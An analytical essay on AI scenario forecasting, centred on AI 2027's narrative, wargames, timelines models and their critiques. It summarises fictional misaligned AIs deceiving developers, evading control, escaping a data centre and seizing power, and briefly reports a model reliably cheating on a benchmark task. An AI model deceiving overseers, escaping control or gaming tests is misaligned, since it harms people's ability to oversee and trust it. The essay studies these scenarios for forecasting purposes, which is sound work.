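A vague story is more likely to be true than a detailed one, but there is less to learn from it. The *AI 2027* team chose detail and made itself specify, for instance, what its misaligned AIs would want, although Lifland recalls giving the answer it chose a probability of only 10% or 20%.

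Choosing the likeliest event at every step causes a different problem. Suppose some startling event has a 3% chance of happening each month. "Nothing happens" is then always the likeliest next step, at 97%, and a writer who always takes the likeliest step will never include the event. Yet the chance of 24 quiet months in a row is only

0.97²⁴ ≈ 0.48, or 48%.

The event is slightly more likely than not to happen within two years. Now suppose there are five independent kinds of surprise, each with a 3% chance per month. The chance of two years without any of them is

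0.97⁵ˣ²⁴ = 0.97¹²⁰ ≈ 0.026, or 2.6%.

On average, 3.6 surprises would occur in that time. By choosing the most probable step 24 times, the writer has produced a story with far too few of them.

Lifland used the 3% example himself when talking to Filan. He said the team had tried to avoid the problem but probably hadn't gone far enough, and perhaps should have "sampled more crazy things happening". He also saw why a writer might hesitate to include a bizarre event, since critics would single it out and would usually be right that it was unlikely.

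Leaving out surprises can also make a story too fast. In a post responding to reactions to *AI 2027*, the team imagined a 30% chance each of a market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest. If the three are independent, the probabilities are:

| Number of shocks | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 34% |
| Exactly one | 44% |
| Exactly two | 19% |
| All three | 3% |

Each shock is unlikely, so a story made of the most likely steps includes none of them, although there is a 66% chance that at least one happens. Any of the three would probably slow AI down, which the team gives as one reason its median date was later than its modal date. The writer Yitzi responded with a scenario in which all three happen and the intelligence explosion is delayed until the next decade. On these figures, that story is even less typical than one without any shocks.

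To get a more realistic number of surprises, a writer could list the possible ones, give each a monthly probability and use random numbers to decide which occur. A single draw might put a war in the first chapter and change everything after it, so it would be worth drawing several times and sketching a page or two for each result.

### Two endings

The story of *AI 2027* splits in the autumn of 2027. Researchers at OpenBrain, the fictional American company, have found signs that its most advanced AI, Agent-4, is working against them, and a whistleblower has told the press. A committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while a Chinese competitor is only two months behind.

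In the race ending, OpenBrain carries on. Agent-4 builds a successor that serves its own goals, AIs gradually take over running companies and governments, and in 2030 they kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain delays for a few months and switches to a safer way of building AI. The resulting systems seem to do what people want, though a few people may still hold most of the power.

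The team wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible to them, then added the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point. Lifland told Filan that they also added it to work out what success would look like and which decisions would lead to it. He said they worried that a single ending would make them seem more certain than they were, and hoped that two would appeal to a wider audience.

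For a while, the authors tried to write a second ending in which humanity would survive even if two or three months weren't enough to make AI safe. They couldn't make it realistic, because it needed governments to accept a much longer delay in the middle of a race. In the published version, OpenBrain can't be confident that its fixes have worked, and people are lucky that they have. The authors say this ending isn't a recommendation.

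Lifland considers the failed attempts informative, and they are some evidence that a short lead makes a safe outcome difficult. But the authors had already fixed the size of the lead and the hostility between the two countries, so the difficulty partly follows from those choices. A writer who assumed friendlier governments or slower progress might have found a robust ending easy to write.

The AI researcher Wei Dai noticed a weak point even in the published version. Agent-4 handles OpenBrain's cybersecurity, so it should know that the researchers have caught it, yet it lets them lock the shared memory through which its copies communicate. Kokotajlo had already considered this objection and left the story as it was. He replied that Agent-4 might be brilliant at research but poor at office politics, or that the committee might act before Agent-4 finds out. He also accepted that readers could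 count this weakness against the plausibility of the slowdown ending.

Misaligned AI kills all humans in the race ending, but Lifland puts the chance that it would do so below 50%, partly because keeping them alive would take so few of its resources. He thinks many of his co-authors put the chance close to 50% when they wrote the story.

### Letting other people make the next move

When its draft reached 2027, the team stopped writing, ran some tabletop exercises and then continued. Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that the team considered using the events of one exercise as the plot, but decided to write its own and borrow ideas from the exercises.

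One of those ideas was a reliable lie detector. A player suggested having very capable AIs design it, and nobody could see why that wouldn't work. In the game, two countries could now test each other's leaders every day to see whether they were keeping to a treaty, which made a treaty much easier to agree on. The American president also used it to test officials for loyalty, found that many had been pretending, and set off a coup and a countercoup. Kokotajlo calls this perhaps his favourite example of something the authors hadn't thought about at all.

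The AI Futures Project has run the exercise more than 30 times. Each game takes four hours and works for 8 to 14 players. Participants have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff, and journalists. The game begins at the point in the story, April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen a copy.

The team started there because it considered this the last point in the story where its prediction was anywhere near robust. It thought governments were unlikely to intervene heavily before a company had automated research engineering, and that no company would soon be secure enough to keep China out. It expected major governments to consider extreme measures after April 2027, so the outcome would depend on how they reacted to one another.

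Most runs end with superintelligence. There are always cyberattacks, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few games have ended in a world war. These results are little evidence of how likely the opening situation is, since the organisers chose it. Players who begin with a stolen AI and a close race will naturally use cyberattacks. The organisers could vary the start to see how much the results depend on it, and they have done this at least once. *Reflections from an AI Futures TTX*, a player's account, mentions an earlier game in which the American government was unusually competent and worried about AI, and led an international agreement to pause.

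Games help writers notice when an actor in a scenario would gain by acting differently, which is easy to miss when writing alone. For example, an author whose plot needs a government to sign a treaty may forget that the government would gain by cheating. The AI Futures Project recommends asking "Is the world in equilibrium?", meaning whether every actor has already done whatever serves it best, given what the others are doing. In a game, each actor has a player whose job is to look for such opportunities. One reader objected that real leaders often act out of pride or on a whim. A game can allow for this if the instructions describe the leader's character as well as the country's interests.

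The technique is much older than AI forecasting. In the mid-1950s, analysts at RAND ran political games in which specialists played Cold War governments. Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked on nuclear strategy there, argued in 1961 that a conflict could unfold in too many ways for straightforward analysis to map, and that games generated this complexity.

RAND now runs games about AGI too. Rich Girven reports that its team has held 52 two-hour games using nine crisis scenarios, and describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness". *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) summarises four runs of one scenario, in which players form a committee of the US National Security Council and recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Because all the players advise the same government, the exercise can reveal gaps in that government's plans but not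 how a rival would respond.

Intelligence Rising is closer to the AI Futures game. Its players act as the American and Chinese governments and as AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, and race to build more powerful systems. The facilitators have written up lessons from 43 games, played over four years and totalling almost 200 hours.

### How well role-play predicts

In 1999 the New Zealand government split up its electricity generator. Executives at a competitor, Contact Energy, played the new companies' managers in a series of trading simulations to learn how those companies would behave. The results contradicted their beliefs about the market so strongly that the executives ignored them. The simulations turned out to be right, and one of Contact's managers later said the company had learned this "to our cost".

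Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, tells this story at the start of an experiment on whether role-play predicts decisions in real conflicts. Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, used six conflicts that participants were unlikely to recognise, including a nurses' pay dispute, a quarrel over revenue between American football players and team owners, and a disguised version of an investment decision at British Steel. He compared three methods:

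- In the role-plays, mostly by university students, each person received one role, read about the conflict and then acted it out with the others, usually for up to an hour. The group's decision counted as its forecast.
- Game theorists read the same material and predicted the decision using their expertise.
- Other participants, with no special knowledge, read the material and simply judged what would happen.

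Everyone chose from the same list of possible decisions, so Green could also calculate how often a random guess would be right. After critics suggested that the conflicts might not have suited game theory, *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004) kept five of them and added three conflicts of the kinds that game theorists preferred.

| Method | Correct in 2002 (six conflicts) | Correct in 2004 (eight conflicts) |
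|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 64% | 62% |
| Game theorists | 37% | 31% |
| Unaided judgement | 28% | 32% |
| Random choice | 27% | |

The large difference isn't explained only by the ignorance of the students who used unaided judgement. In his doctoral thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, Green (2003) also tested experts on conflict, and only about one in three of their unaided forecasts was correct. That rose to 45% when they used structured analogies, a method in which experts systematically compare the case with similar past conflicts. Structured analogies are an easier option for a writer who can't assemble a dozen players.

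The evidence has weaknesses. Eight conflicts are a small sample, and only 21 of the 558 game theorists Green first approached returned a forecast. The role-play results for four of the original six conflicts came from earlier work by J. Scott Armstrong. In *Assessing Game Theory, Role Playing, and Unaided Judgment*, Armstrong argued that the flaws in Green's design favoured game theory, so role-play's true advantage was probably larger. He may be right, but he had a stake in role-play.

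A race for superintelligence is also very different from a nurses' strike. Green's players started from a real past situation and picked one decision from a list, whereas players in an AI exercise start from a situation the organisers have predicted and make a chain of decisions without a list. If role-play predicted each decision correctly 62% of the time, and the errors were independent, it would predict four in a row correctly 15% of the time. Some players may also have to act as an AI whose motives nobody knows.

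Green's results better support a smaller kind of game. A writer who needs to know whether China would accept a particular treaty could give several groups the same short briefing, have them negotiate for an hour and count the outcomes. A single long game wouldn't show how often its outcome would recur. In Green's study, 18 of 22 groups reached the same settlement as the real nurses, and 10 of 17 matched the British Steel decision, so the most common result was correct in both cases.

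### Bets, bounties and rival scenarios

Reviewers had mostly commented on the story before publication. To find errors afterwards, the team offered money:

- $100 for an error in its work.
- At least $250 for changing its mind about an important forecast, if it would then have written the scenario substantially differently.
- $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario.
- Bets with anyone who disagreed about a forecast.

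Diego Basch and Jan Kulveit made the first two confirmed bets. Basch bet $100 at even odds that AI wouldn't reach the superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028. Kulveit bet that *AI 2027* would turn out less accurate than *What 2026 looks like*. The team wins $800 if *AI 2027* proves as accurate by April 2028 and pays $100 if it doesn't, so it breaks even if its chance of winning is one in nine. The announcement includes the joke that "we're basically giving money away to Jan", so its writer apparently thought the chance was lower than that.

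Most other offers were effectively bets on whether an intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 or 2028. Ten such bets would test the team's judgement hardly better than one, so the team asked for conditional bets on what else would happen if an explosion did occur.

Kokotajlo told Sun that the scenario contest attracted about 15 entries, mostly of very low quality. In one, life was normal until a superintelligence suddenly broke out of its data centre and took over. In another, the Pope gave a speech and the world moved to global governance. Kokotajlo marked both down for plausibility, though he thought either could perhaps happen. He looks for a coherent story that explains, period by period, why AI improves and how this affects politics and ordinary life. Many entries skipped years or left important questions unanswered.

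Lifland was disappointed too, especially since the scenario had received about as much attention as he had thought possible. He told Filan that the rival scenarios weren't as exciting as the team had hoped and that few people had built on the work in depth. The team found specific criticism more useful, notably of its timelines model. This isn't very surprising, since a critic can check one assumption in a few days, while a full scenario has to cover technology, politics and economics at once, which is a lot of work for $2,500.

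Kokotajlo has had more success with a modest format. Participants each get three hours to write a scenario, then an hour to read one another's. At one event the organisers taped the scenarios to a wall, from the fastest timeline to the slowest. Two people with dated scenarios can find the point where they diverge, and so when events will show who was right. A newcomer can also accept *AI 2027* up to the first event they don't believe and write their own continuation from there.

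### Why write a story at all?

Most forecasters answer bounded questions, such as whether an event will happen by a certain date. Kokotajlo supports this kind of forecasting and thinks narrative complements it. In an interview with Clara Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, he argued, as he had in 2021, that writing a possibility out tests how plausible it is. An outcome that sounded crazy may turn out to need only ordinary steps, and a familiar idea may have plot holes that the writer can't fix. He also said that stories help when people misunderstand each other's use of abstractions such as "fast takeoff", because each person can point to the events they have in mind.

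Separate forecasts can also be hard to combine. A forecaster might give reasonable answers about chip exports, election results and AI research without noticing that one answer would change the others. While at OpenAI, Kokotajlo wrote an unpublished scenario in which one company pulled ahead, and realised that its rivals would then have a selfish reason to demand safety regulation. In *AI 2027*, the trailing companies do this in July 2027.

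Sun objected that each step in the scenario may sound reasonable, but their probabilities multiply. Ten steps that each have an 80% chance, given the ones before, have only an 11% chance of all happening. Kokotajlo agreed that this exact scenario was extremely unlikely. He still expected broad similarities between the story and real events, and hoped that more scenarios would show readers a tree of possible futures. Detail can also make a story seem more likely than it is, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges this risk for both writers and readers.

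His reply works for details that don't affect the conclusion. If someone other than Vance wins in 2028, most of *AI 2027* can stay as it is. The reply works less well for steps the conclusion depends on, such as AI greatly accelerating AI research. If an ending needs six such steps, and each has an 80% chance given the earlier ones, the ending has about a 26% chance, however plausible every chapter seems.

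The combined probability rises quickly if each step can happen in more than one way. If a second route lifts each of the six steps from 80% to 95%, the chance of the ending is 74%. Lifland argues similarly about the race ending. Once everyone defers to misaligned AIs that run everything, he expects disaster by one route or another, and the biological weapon is just one of them. Critics would therefore do better to ask whether people would ever hand over that much control, and how many separate routes lead there, than to attack the weapon.

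Ordinary narrative doesn't show which steps matter. The AI Futures Project concedes that writing that the United States nationalises AGI "with 38% probability" would be awkward in the middle of a story. The team puts such information in footnotes, expandable boxes and supplements. A shorter scenario could use just a one-page list of the steps its ending depends on, giving the probability of each and any other route to the same result.

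## The quantitative models behind AI 2027

The *AI 2027* team published five research supplements alongside the story, on computing power, timelines, takeoff, AI goals and security. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander credits the supplements with turning a "cool story" into a contribution to a serious debate, and regrets that many readers missed them. Only some of the supplements contain numbers that the team calculated first and then wrote the story to fit, though readers may assume that all of them do.

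Lifland told Filan how each supplement related to the story. The team did most of the computing-power forecast early and used its figures directly in the story. The goals forecast began as a list of guesses about the AIs' goals, and the story uses the guess that seemed most likely. Dean wrote the security forecast and worked on the story's security passages, so the two probably developed together. The timelines and takeoff forecasts came later, when the story's dates were already hard to change. The takeoff forecast influenced the spacing of the milestones, but Lifland said the two supplements otherwise mainly explained the team's reasoning.

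The year came from Kokotajlo's judgement in early 2024. He thought AI was already good at most things except long tasks, which require planning and noticing one's own mistakes, and that companies had hardly begun training AI for those. He also couldn't name a benchmark that would still challenge AI after 2027. Because the team chose the date before finishing the timelines model, an error in the model doesn't refute the story, and the model isn't independent support for the date.

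### Extending the time-horizon trend

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when a leading AI company will have a superhuman coder. To meet its definition, the company must be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 copies of the AI for every human research engineer it employs, and each copy must finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

Their simpler method extends METR's time-horizon trend. It starts from 15 minutes, the horizon at 80% success of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from February 2025. The forecaster then chooses the horizon a superhuman coder would need, and counts the doublings in between:

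doublings = log₂(horizon needed / horizon now)

Suppose an AI's time horizon is 30 minutes and must reach 167 hours, which is a month of working time. It has to grow by a factor of 334, or double about 8.4 times. Lifland and Jurkovic's median estimate for the doubling time was 4.5 months, a compromise between METR's long-run figure of 7 months and faster recent growth. At 4.5 months each, 8.4 doublings take about 38 months.

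They also considered a "superexponential" trend, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, the next 4.05, the next about 3.6, and *n* doublings take

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months.

That comes to 26 months for 8.4 doublings. As *n* grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total stays below 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months. The AI passes every finite horizon, including a million years, within that time.

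The two forecasters disagreed widely about the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic's median was six weeks of work. Lifland's was ten years, mostly because METR's tasks are tidier than real ones, so he wanted a higher score on them before he would trust an AI with a company's code. Starting from 15 minutes, and ignoring any help that AI gives to AI research, their choices work out like this:

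| | Horizon needed | Doublings | Time at a constant 4.5 months | Time if each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic | 1.5 working months | 10.0 | 45 months | 29 months |
| Lifland | 10 working years | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |

Lifland's horizon is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's. This adds more than two years if every doubling takes the same time, but less than eight months if each doubling takes less time than the last. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the shape of the curve, which the data did little to settle. Lifland gave each of these two versions a 45% chance and left 10% for doublings that take progressively longer.

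The model then adds a median of four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one month because companies have better models internally than the ones they release. It also shortens the remaining time because AI increasingly speeds up AI research. The model repeats this calculation thousands of times, drawing most inputs at random from ranges the forecasters considered plausible. Both forecasters got a median of 2027. Lifland's 80% range ran from 2025 to 2039.

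### Adding up the gaps

Lifland put more weight on the other method, "benchmarks and gaps". It begins with RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks with automatic scoring. Lifland and Jurkovic used five of its seven tasks, dropping one because an AI could succeed at it by luck and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the best scores so far, which suggested that AI would match the best humans' eight-hour results in 2026. Lifland then widened this by hand to a range from late 2025 to the start of 2031.

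An AI that does well on such a test still can't replace a company's engineers. The forecasters listed what it would lack and estimated how many months each gap would take to close at the 2024 rate of progress. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplied a separate set of estimates from two professional forecasters. These are the medians, in months:

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
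| Much longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague goals and no automatic feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to leading AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Higher speed and lower cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The columns add up to roughly 43, 33 and 75 months. After accounting for AI's growing help with research, the model gave median dates for a superhuman coder of 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch.

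These estimates are less certain than their decimals suggest, though critics can see each guess behind them and replace it. To estimate the feedback gap, Lifland guessed that it would take 1 to 18 months before AI could work without repeated attempts and automatic scores. He multiplied this by 2 to 10, because real work is even vaguer, and then by 10% to 50%, because an AI that had closed the earlier gaps would already have solved much of the problem. He asked o3-mini, an OpenAI model, to combine the ranges, got 0.8 to 45 months and decided that this seemed roughly right.

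Both methods leave out wars, recessions and regulation, as well as mistakes in the methods themselves. When the forecasters allowed for everything they could think of, Lifland's median moved to 2030, Jurkovic's to 2028 and FutureSearch's to 2033.

### From superhuman coder to superintelligence

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) assumed that a superhuman coder would exist in March 2027 and estimated how long superintelligence would take from there. For each stage, they estimated how long human researchers would need to reach the next milestone without AI's help and with a fixed amount of computing power. They then divided that time by a research-speed multiplier, which is the number of weeks of unaided progress on algorithms that a company makes in one week with AI.

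| Milestone | Multiplier | Human-only time to the next milestone (median) | Median date | Date in the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none | March 2027 (assumed) | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years | July 2027 | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years | November 2027 | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence | 2,000 | | April 2028 | December 2027 |

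Take the four years between the superhuman coder and the superhuman researcher. At a constant multiplier of 5 they would shrink to 9.6 months, and at 25 to about two months. In fact the multiplier climbs from 5 to 25 along the way. If it rises by the same percentage with each equal step of progress, the stage takes

(4 / 5) × (1 − 5/25) / ln(25/5) ≈ 0.40 years,

or just under five months. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median was a little lower, at 0.3 years, because they thought the first superhuman coder might already be a superhuman researcher. The same formula turns the 19 years into 0.30 and the 95 years into 0.16, which match their published medians. Altogether, 118 years of human research fit into about ten months.

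The forecast depends on the multipliers, and the evidence for them is weak. For the superhuman coder, Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that coding would become about 100 times faster but experiments would still take time to run. They listed ways in which plentiful coding labour could ease that bottleneck, such as concentrating computing power on the most urgent project (a gain of 1.5 to 3 times) and catching bugs before they ruin an experiment. Their combined estimate of the multiplier was 5.8, and they settled on 5.

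The same method gave 417 for the superhuman researcher. The forecasters thought this was too high and used two survey-based estimates instead, 26 and 24. They found the agreement surprising, but both estimates include the same factor of 2.5 for making every researcher as good as the best one. That factor came from a survey of eight friends at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. If listing gains overshot by a factor of 17 at this milestone, it's also hard to see a reason to trust it at the previous one.

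Kokotajlo and Lifland were open about their uncertainty. Their 80% range for the length of the last human-only stage is 2.4 years to 1 million years, and their range for the arrival of superintelligence is June 2027 to after 2100.

### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal went through the code of the timelines model. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), titotal called the model's structure "highly questionable" and found very little checking against real data. The AI Futures Project replied in full that December in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. The team rejected most of the criticisms but accepted that the model had contained real errors, and paid titotal $500 for finding some of them.

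titotal objected that the superexponential curve reaches infinity after 45 months whatever the starting time horizon, because the limit depends only on the first doubling time and the 10% reduction. A Reddit user changed the starting horizon in the simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the median date for a superhuman coder was still 2035. titotal accepted that a curve can be a useful approximation before it breaks down, but saw no good reason to choose this one over the many others that grow faster than an exponential.

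The team replied that anyone who changes the starting horizon should also change the doubling time. If doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, an AI with a horizon of nanoseconds should have a much longer doubling time, which shifts the whole curve to later dates. The team also defended the idea of an infinite horizon. An AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has no length at which it starts to fail, so the horizon must eventually shoot upwards. Very long tasks may all draw on the same few skills, such as planning and correcting mistakes. An AI able to do a 100-year project would then need to learn little more to do a 200-year one.

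That deals with the nanoseconds but leaves open when the curve should bend, and the date depends heavily on that. If each doubling took 5% less time instead of 10%, the limit would be 90 months rather than 45. titotal also thought long tasks might be harder for AI to learn because there are fewer worked examples of them. Filan objected that METR times only the people who succeed. If one person in 10,000 can do a task in an hour and an AI manages it 30% of the time, the AI beats almost everyone but still falls short of a one-hour horizon at 50% success.

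The team admitted that its original case for the curve was underdeveloped and dropped one of the arguments. Even so, it now thinks it should have given superexponential growth a probability above 45%. According to *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, as posted on the discussion site LessWrong, Lifland tested the curve by estimating how hard various doublings would be before looking at what his estimates implied. He concluded that the curve was too steep at short horizons compared with long ones. The team couldn't find a better, equally simple curve, so it kept this one and reduced the median shrinkage to 8% per doubling.

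titotal also complained that the model treated two uncertain inputs as exact, namely the starting horizon of 15 minutes and the 10% reduction. Lifland had already put a range on the reduction in an update in May, which moved his medians by only about a month. The team didn't think a range for the starting horizon would matter much either, and this seems right. If the true figure were half or twice as large, the constant-doubling forecast would move by one doubling, or 4.5 months. titotal had the stronger case on the reduction, since a wider range can leave the median almost unchanged and still make very early or very late dates more likely.

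He found more serious problems by running the model backwards. A model of how AI improves should roughly reproduce the past, but the superexponential version fitted METR's earlier measurements badly. The research-speed multiplier also fell below 1 for past years, which would mean that AI was slowing research down then.

The cause was a bug. Lifland had meant the gain from AI, which is the multiplier minus 1, to grow by a steady percentage. The code applied the percentage to the multiplier itself. Halfway between a multiplier of 1.1 and one of 8.5, the two versions give very different results:

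- As Lifland intended: 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.87
- As the code had it: √(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.06

The published model therefore greatly overstated how much AI speeds up research in the years before a superhuman coder. Fixing the bug moved the median nine months later. It also made the superexponential curve fit the past well, though the team called this partly luck because it hadn't tested the fit before publishing. That test would have revealed the bug, which is a good reason to run models like this backwards before publishing them.

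Finally, titotal objected to a graph that the team had put on its website and shared on social media. The graph showed a time-horizon curve reaching a superhuman coder in March 2027, and Kokotajlo and Alexander pointed to it when new AI models landed near the curve. But the curve hadn't come from the timelines model. The team explained that it was a simplified illustration of the story, and that Lifland had run out of time to replace it with a real model run. While preparing the reply, the team found that the curve also had a bug that made it rise too steeply in 2025. The team apologised, labelled the graph properly and added real model runs.

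The team argued that the mistake had weakened its case, because the same results would have looked even more impressive next to the model's lower curve. That may be true of the speed of progress, but a few points near a line don't show whether the trend will keep bending upwards, and the team accepted that the results gave little evidence either way.

Peter Johnson, another critic, had found further problems, mainly that the model didn't account for research getting harder as the easy ideas run out. With all the corrections, Lifland's median from the time-horizon method moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and his probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The team called revisions of this size normal in a young field. They nearly doubled the median time to a superhuman coder, which was originally less than two and a half years.

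titotal and Lifland still disagree about what to do with such a model. titotal declined to offer his own because he thought precise dates would only make people overconfident. He recommended plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. Lifland replied that people can't avoid betting on a date. For example, someone who spends three years at law school is assuming that AI won't soon make the degree worthless, even if they never estimate a date. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response on LessWrong, praised titotal's technical work but said he was much too sure of his philosophical conclusions. A rough model is useful for finding out which assumptions change the answer, even to people who don't believe the exact month it predicts.

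### The model that replaced it

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) came out on the last day of that December. It drops RE-Bench and combines timelines and takeoff in one simulation with three stages:

1. AI takes over more and more of the coding, until a company has an automated coder.
2. AI acquires "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them, until it matches the best human researcher.
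3. AI improves itself without human researchers, possibly as far as superintelligence.

The time-horizon trend still determines the predicted date of the automated coder, but the horizon now grows with "effective compute" instead of with time. Effective compute is the computing power used for training, multiplied by a factor for better algorithms. The horizon therefore grows more slowly if investment in chips slows down, and faster if AI speeds up research.

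With Lifland's median inputs and a superexponential trend, the old time-horizon model had predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027. The new model predicted December 2031. The team attributed the difference of about five years to four changes:

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI contributes less to research before it can fully automate coding | 2 years |
| New estimates for the inputs, mostly about the time horizon | 1 year |
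| Slower growth in computing power and research staff | 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power as well as labour | 1 year |

Only 0.6 of those years came from time horizons growing more slowly than the team had expected. Most of the rest came from corrections the team made to its old model after changing its mind about how AI research works.

Takeoff is also slower in the new model. In the old model, each doubling of AI's contribution to research took about 0.7 times as long as the previous one, so growth was explosive. In the new model's median case, improvements in research taste alone make each doubling take 20% longer than the last, so a rapid takeoff needs extra computing power or other help. Doublings still get faster in 38% of the simulations. Kokotajlo said he didn't trust the model very much on timelines and trusted it less on takeoff.

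He had good reason for his reservations. When he replaced the superexponential trend with an ordinary exponential one and changed nothing else, his forecast for the arrival of an automated coder moved five years later, to 2034. The dispute with titotal about the shape of the curve therefore remained, even with a better simulation.

### Why 2027 was the mode and not the median

A forecaster who thinks an AI milestone could well arrive soon will usually have a median date later than their most likely date, because the milestone could take decades but can't arrive in the past. In Lifland's original gap model, the most likely year for a superhuman coder was 2027, the median was December 2028, and the 80% range extended past 2050.

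A comment under *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* quotes the first footnote on the AI 2027 website's front page, which was there from the start. The footnote describes the scenario as "something like our mode" and puts the team's median for AGI somewhat later. But few people read footnotes, and readers could easily take the year in the title as the team's median.

Nine months later, the confusion led to mistaken news reports. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists several newspapers, including *The Guardian*, that compared the old mode with a new median and so exaggerated the change. Some also mistook the results on the new model's website, which used Lifland's inputs, for Kokotajlo's opinion. The team accepted some blame because it hadn't prominently displayed its old medians or its new modes. Forecasters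 who publish a mode should publish the median beside it and update both together.

Medians cause a further problem in scenarios, because they don't add up. Lifland's medians for two milestones were once three years apart, although his median for the time between them was only 1.25 years. This looks like a mistake but needn't be one. Imagine five equally likely futures:

| Future | Automated coder | Time until superintelligence | Superintelligence |
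|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2028 | 1 year | 2029 |
| B | 2029 | 10 years | 2039 |
| C | 2030 | 1 year | 2031 |
| D | 2031 | 10 years | 2041 |
| E | 2032 | 1 year | 2033 |
| **Median** | **2030** | **1 year** | **2033** |

In most of these futures, superintelligence arrives one year after the automated coder, so the median wait is one year. In the two slow futures, superintelligence arrives late enough to move its median date to 2033, three years after the median date for the automated coder.

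The takeoff supplement shows the same effect. Its three stages have medians of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.16 years, or about nine months in total. Nine months from March 2027 is December 2027, when superintelligence arrives in the story. But the simulation's median for the whole takeoff was 13 months, ending in April 2028. A story that gives every stage its median length will therefore tend to be faster than the median for the whole takeoff.

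### How the forecasts have moved

Kokotajlo and Lifland have published their past median forecasts of when AGI will arrive, defined here as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The earliest medians are reconstructed from forecasts about slightly different milestones.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
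| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Lifland's median moved 29 years earlier between 2021 and the publication of *AI 2027*, far more than the four years it later moved back. The table also shows how a model can influence its maker's forecasts. Lifland moved his median earlier in December 2024 and again in April 2025, partly because early versions of the timelines model gave shorter timelines than he had expected. After correcting the model that July, he moved his median to a later date. He was protected to some extent from the model's errors because he had never adopted its output outright. In April 2025 he gave 2030 for a superhuman coder, although his preferred model's median was December 2028, because he assumed the model contained mistakes he hadn't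 found yet.

The interview with Filan came out in August 2026, but they had recorded it well before then. The team's more recent views are in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the middle of that year. The forecasts had become slightly shorter, and the team had found a measure that it liked better than the time horizon. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up the work of software engineers at AI companies. Kokotajlo estimated it at 2 and assumed that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months. He expected an automated coder once uplift reached 20:

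log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

That points to the spring of 2028. The current uplift is uncertain. A METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, probably an underestimate, while Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4 in a survey. The same calculation gives 33 months starting from 1.2 and 13 months starting from 4. That range is wide, but narrower than the disagreement over time horizons, where forecasters disagree on whether an automated coder needs a horizon of weeks or centuries.

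The team also estimated the date from the revenue of AI companies. Kokotajlo got almost the same answer from uplift, revenue and time horizons, which made him a little more confident. He had chosen his inputs without calculating the dates they implied. Still, all three methods rely on the same model of AI research and one person's judgement, and the team acknowledged that it might have favoured inputs that confirmed its existing views. A colleague making a first set of forecasts was more cautious, and put the chance of an automated coder at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035.

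These newer dates all assume that AI advances as fast as the technology allows, with no government slowing it down. The team had been unclear about this before, and some members had included possible slowdowns while others hadn't. A reader who expects regulation, a war or a chip shortage to slow AI should therefore add time to the 2026 forecasts and be careful about comparing them with the earlier ones.

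## Writing a scenario to warn or to recommend

Forecasters want events to match their forecasts, but people who write a warning hope readers will act to prevent what it describes. They therefore claim both that things will go badly if nobody changes course and that the recommended course would be better. A vivid story can make the first claim convincing without giving any evidence for the second.

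A writer's aim also affects which path they pick. Kokotajlo and his co-authors looked for what was most likely to happen next. A writer who wants to warn needs a path that readers will find both alarming and avoidable, and the most likely path may be neither.

### The story of *Europe 2031*

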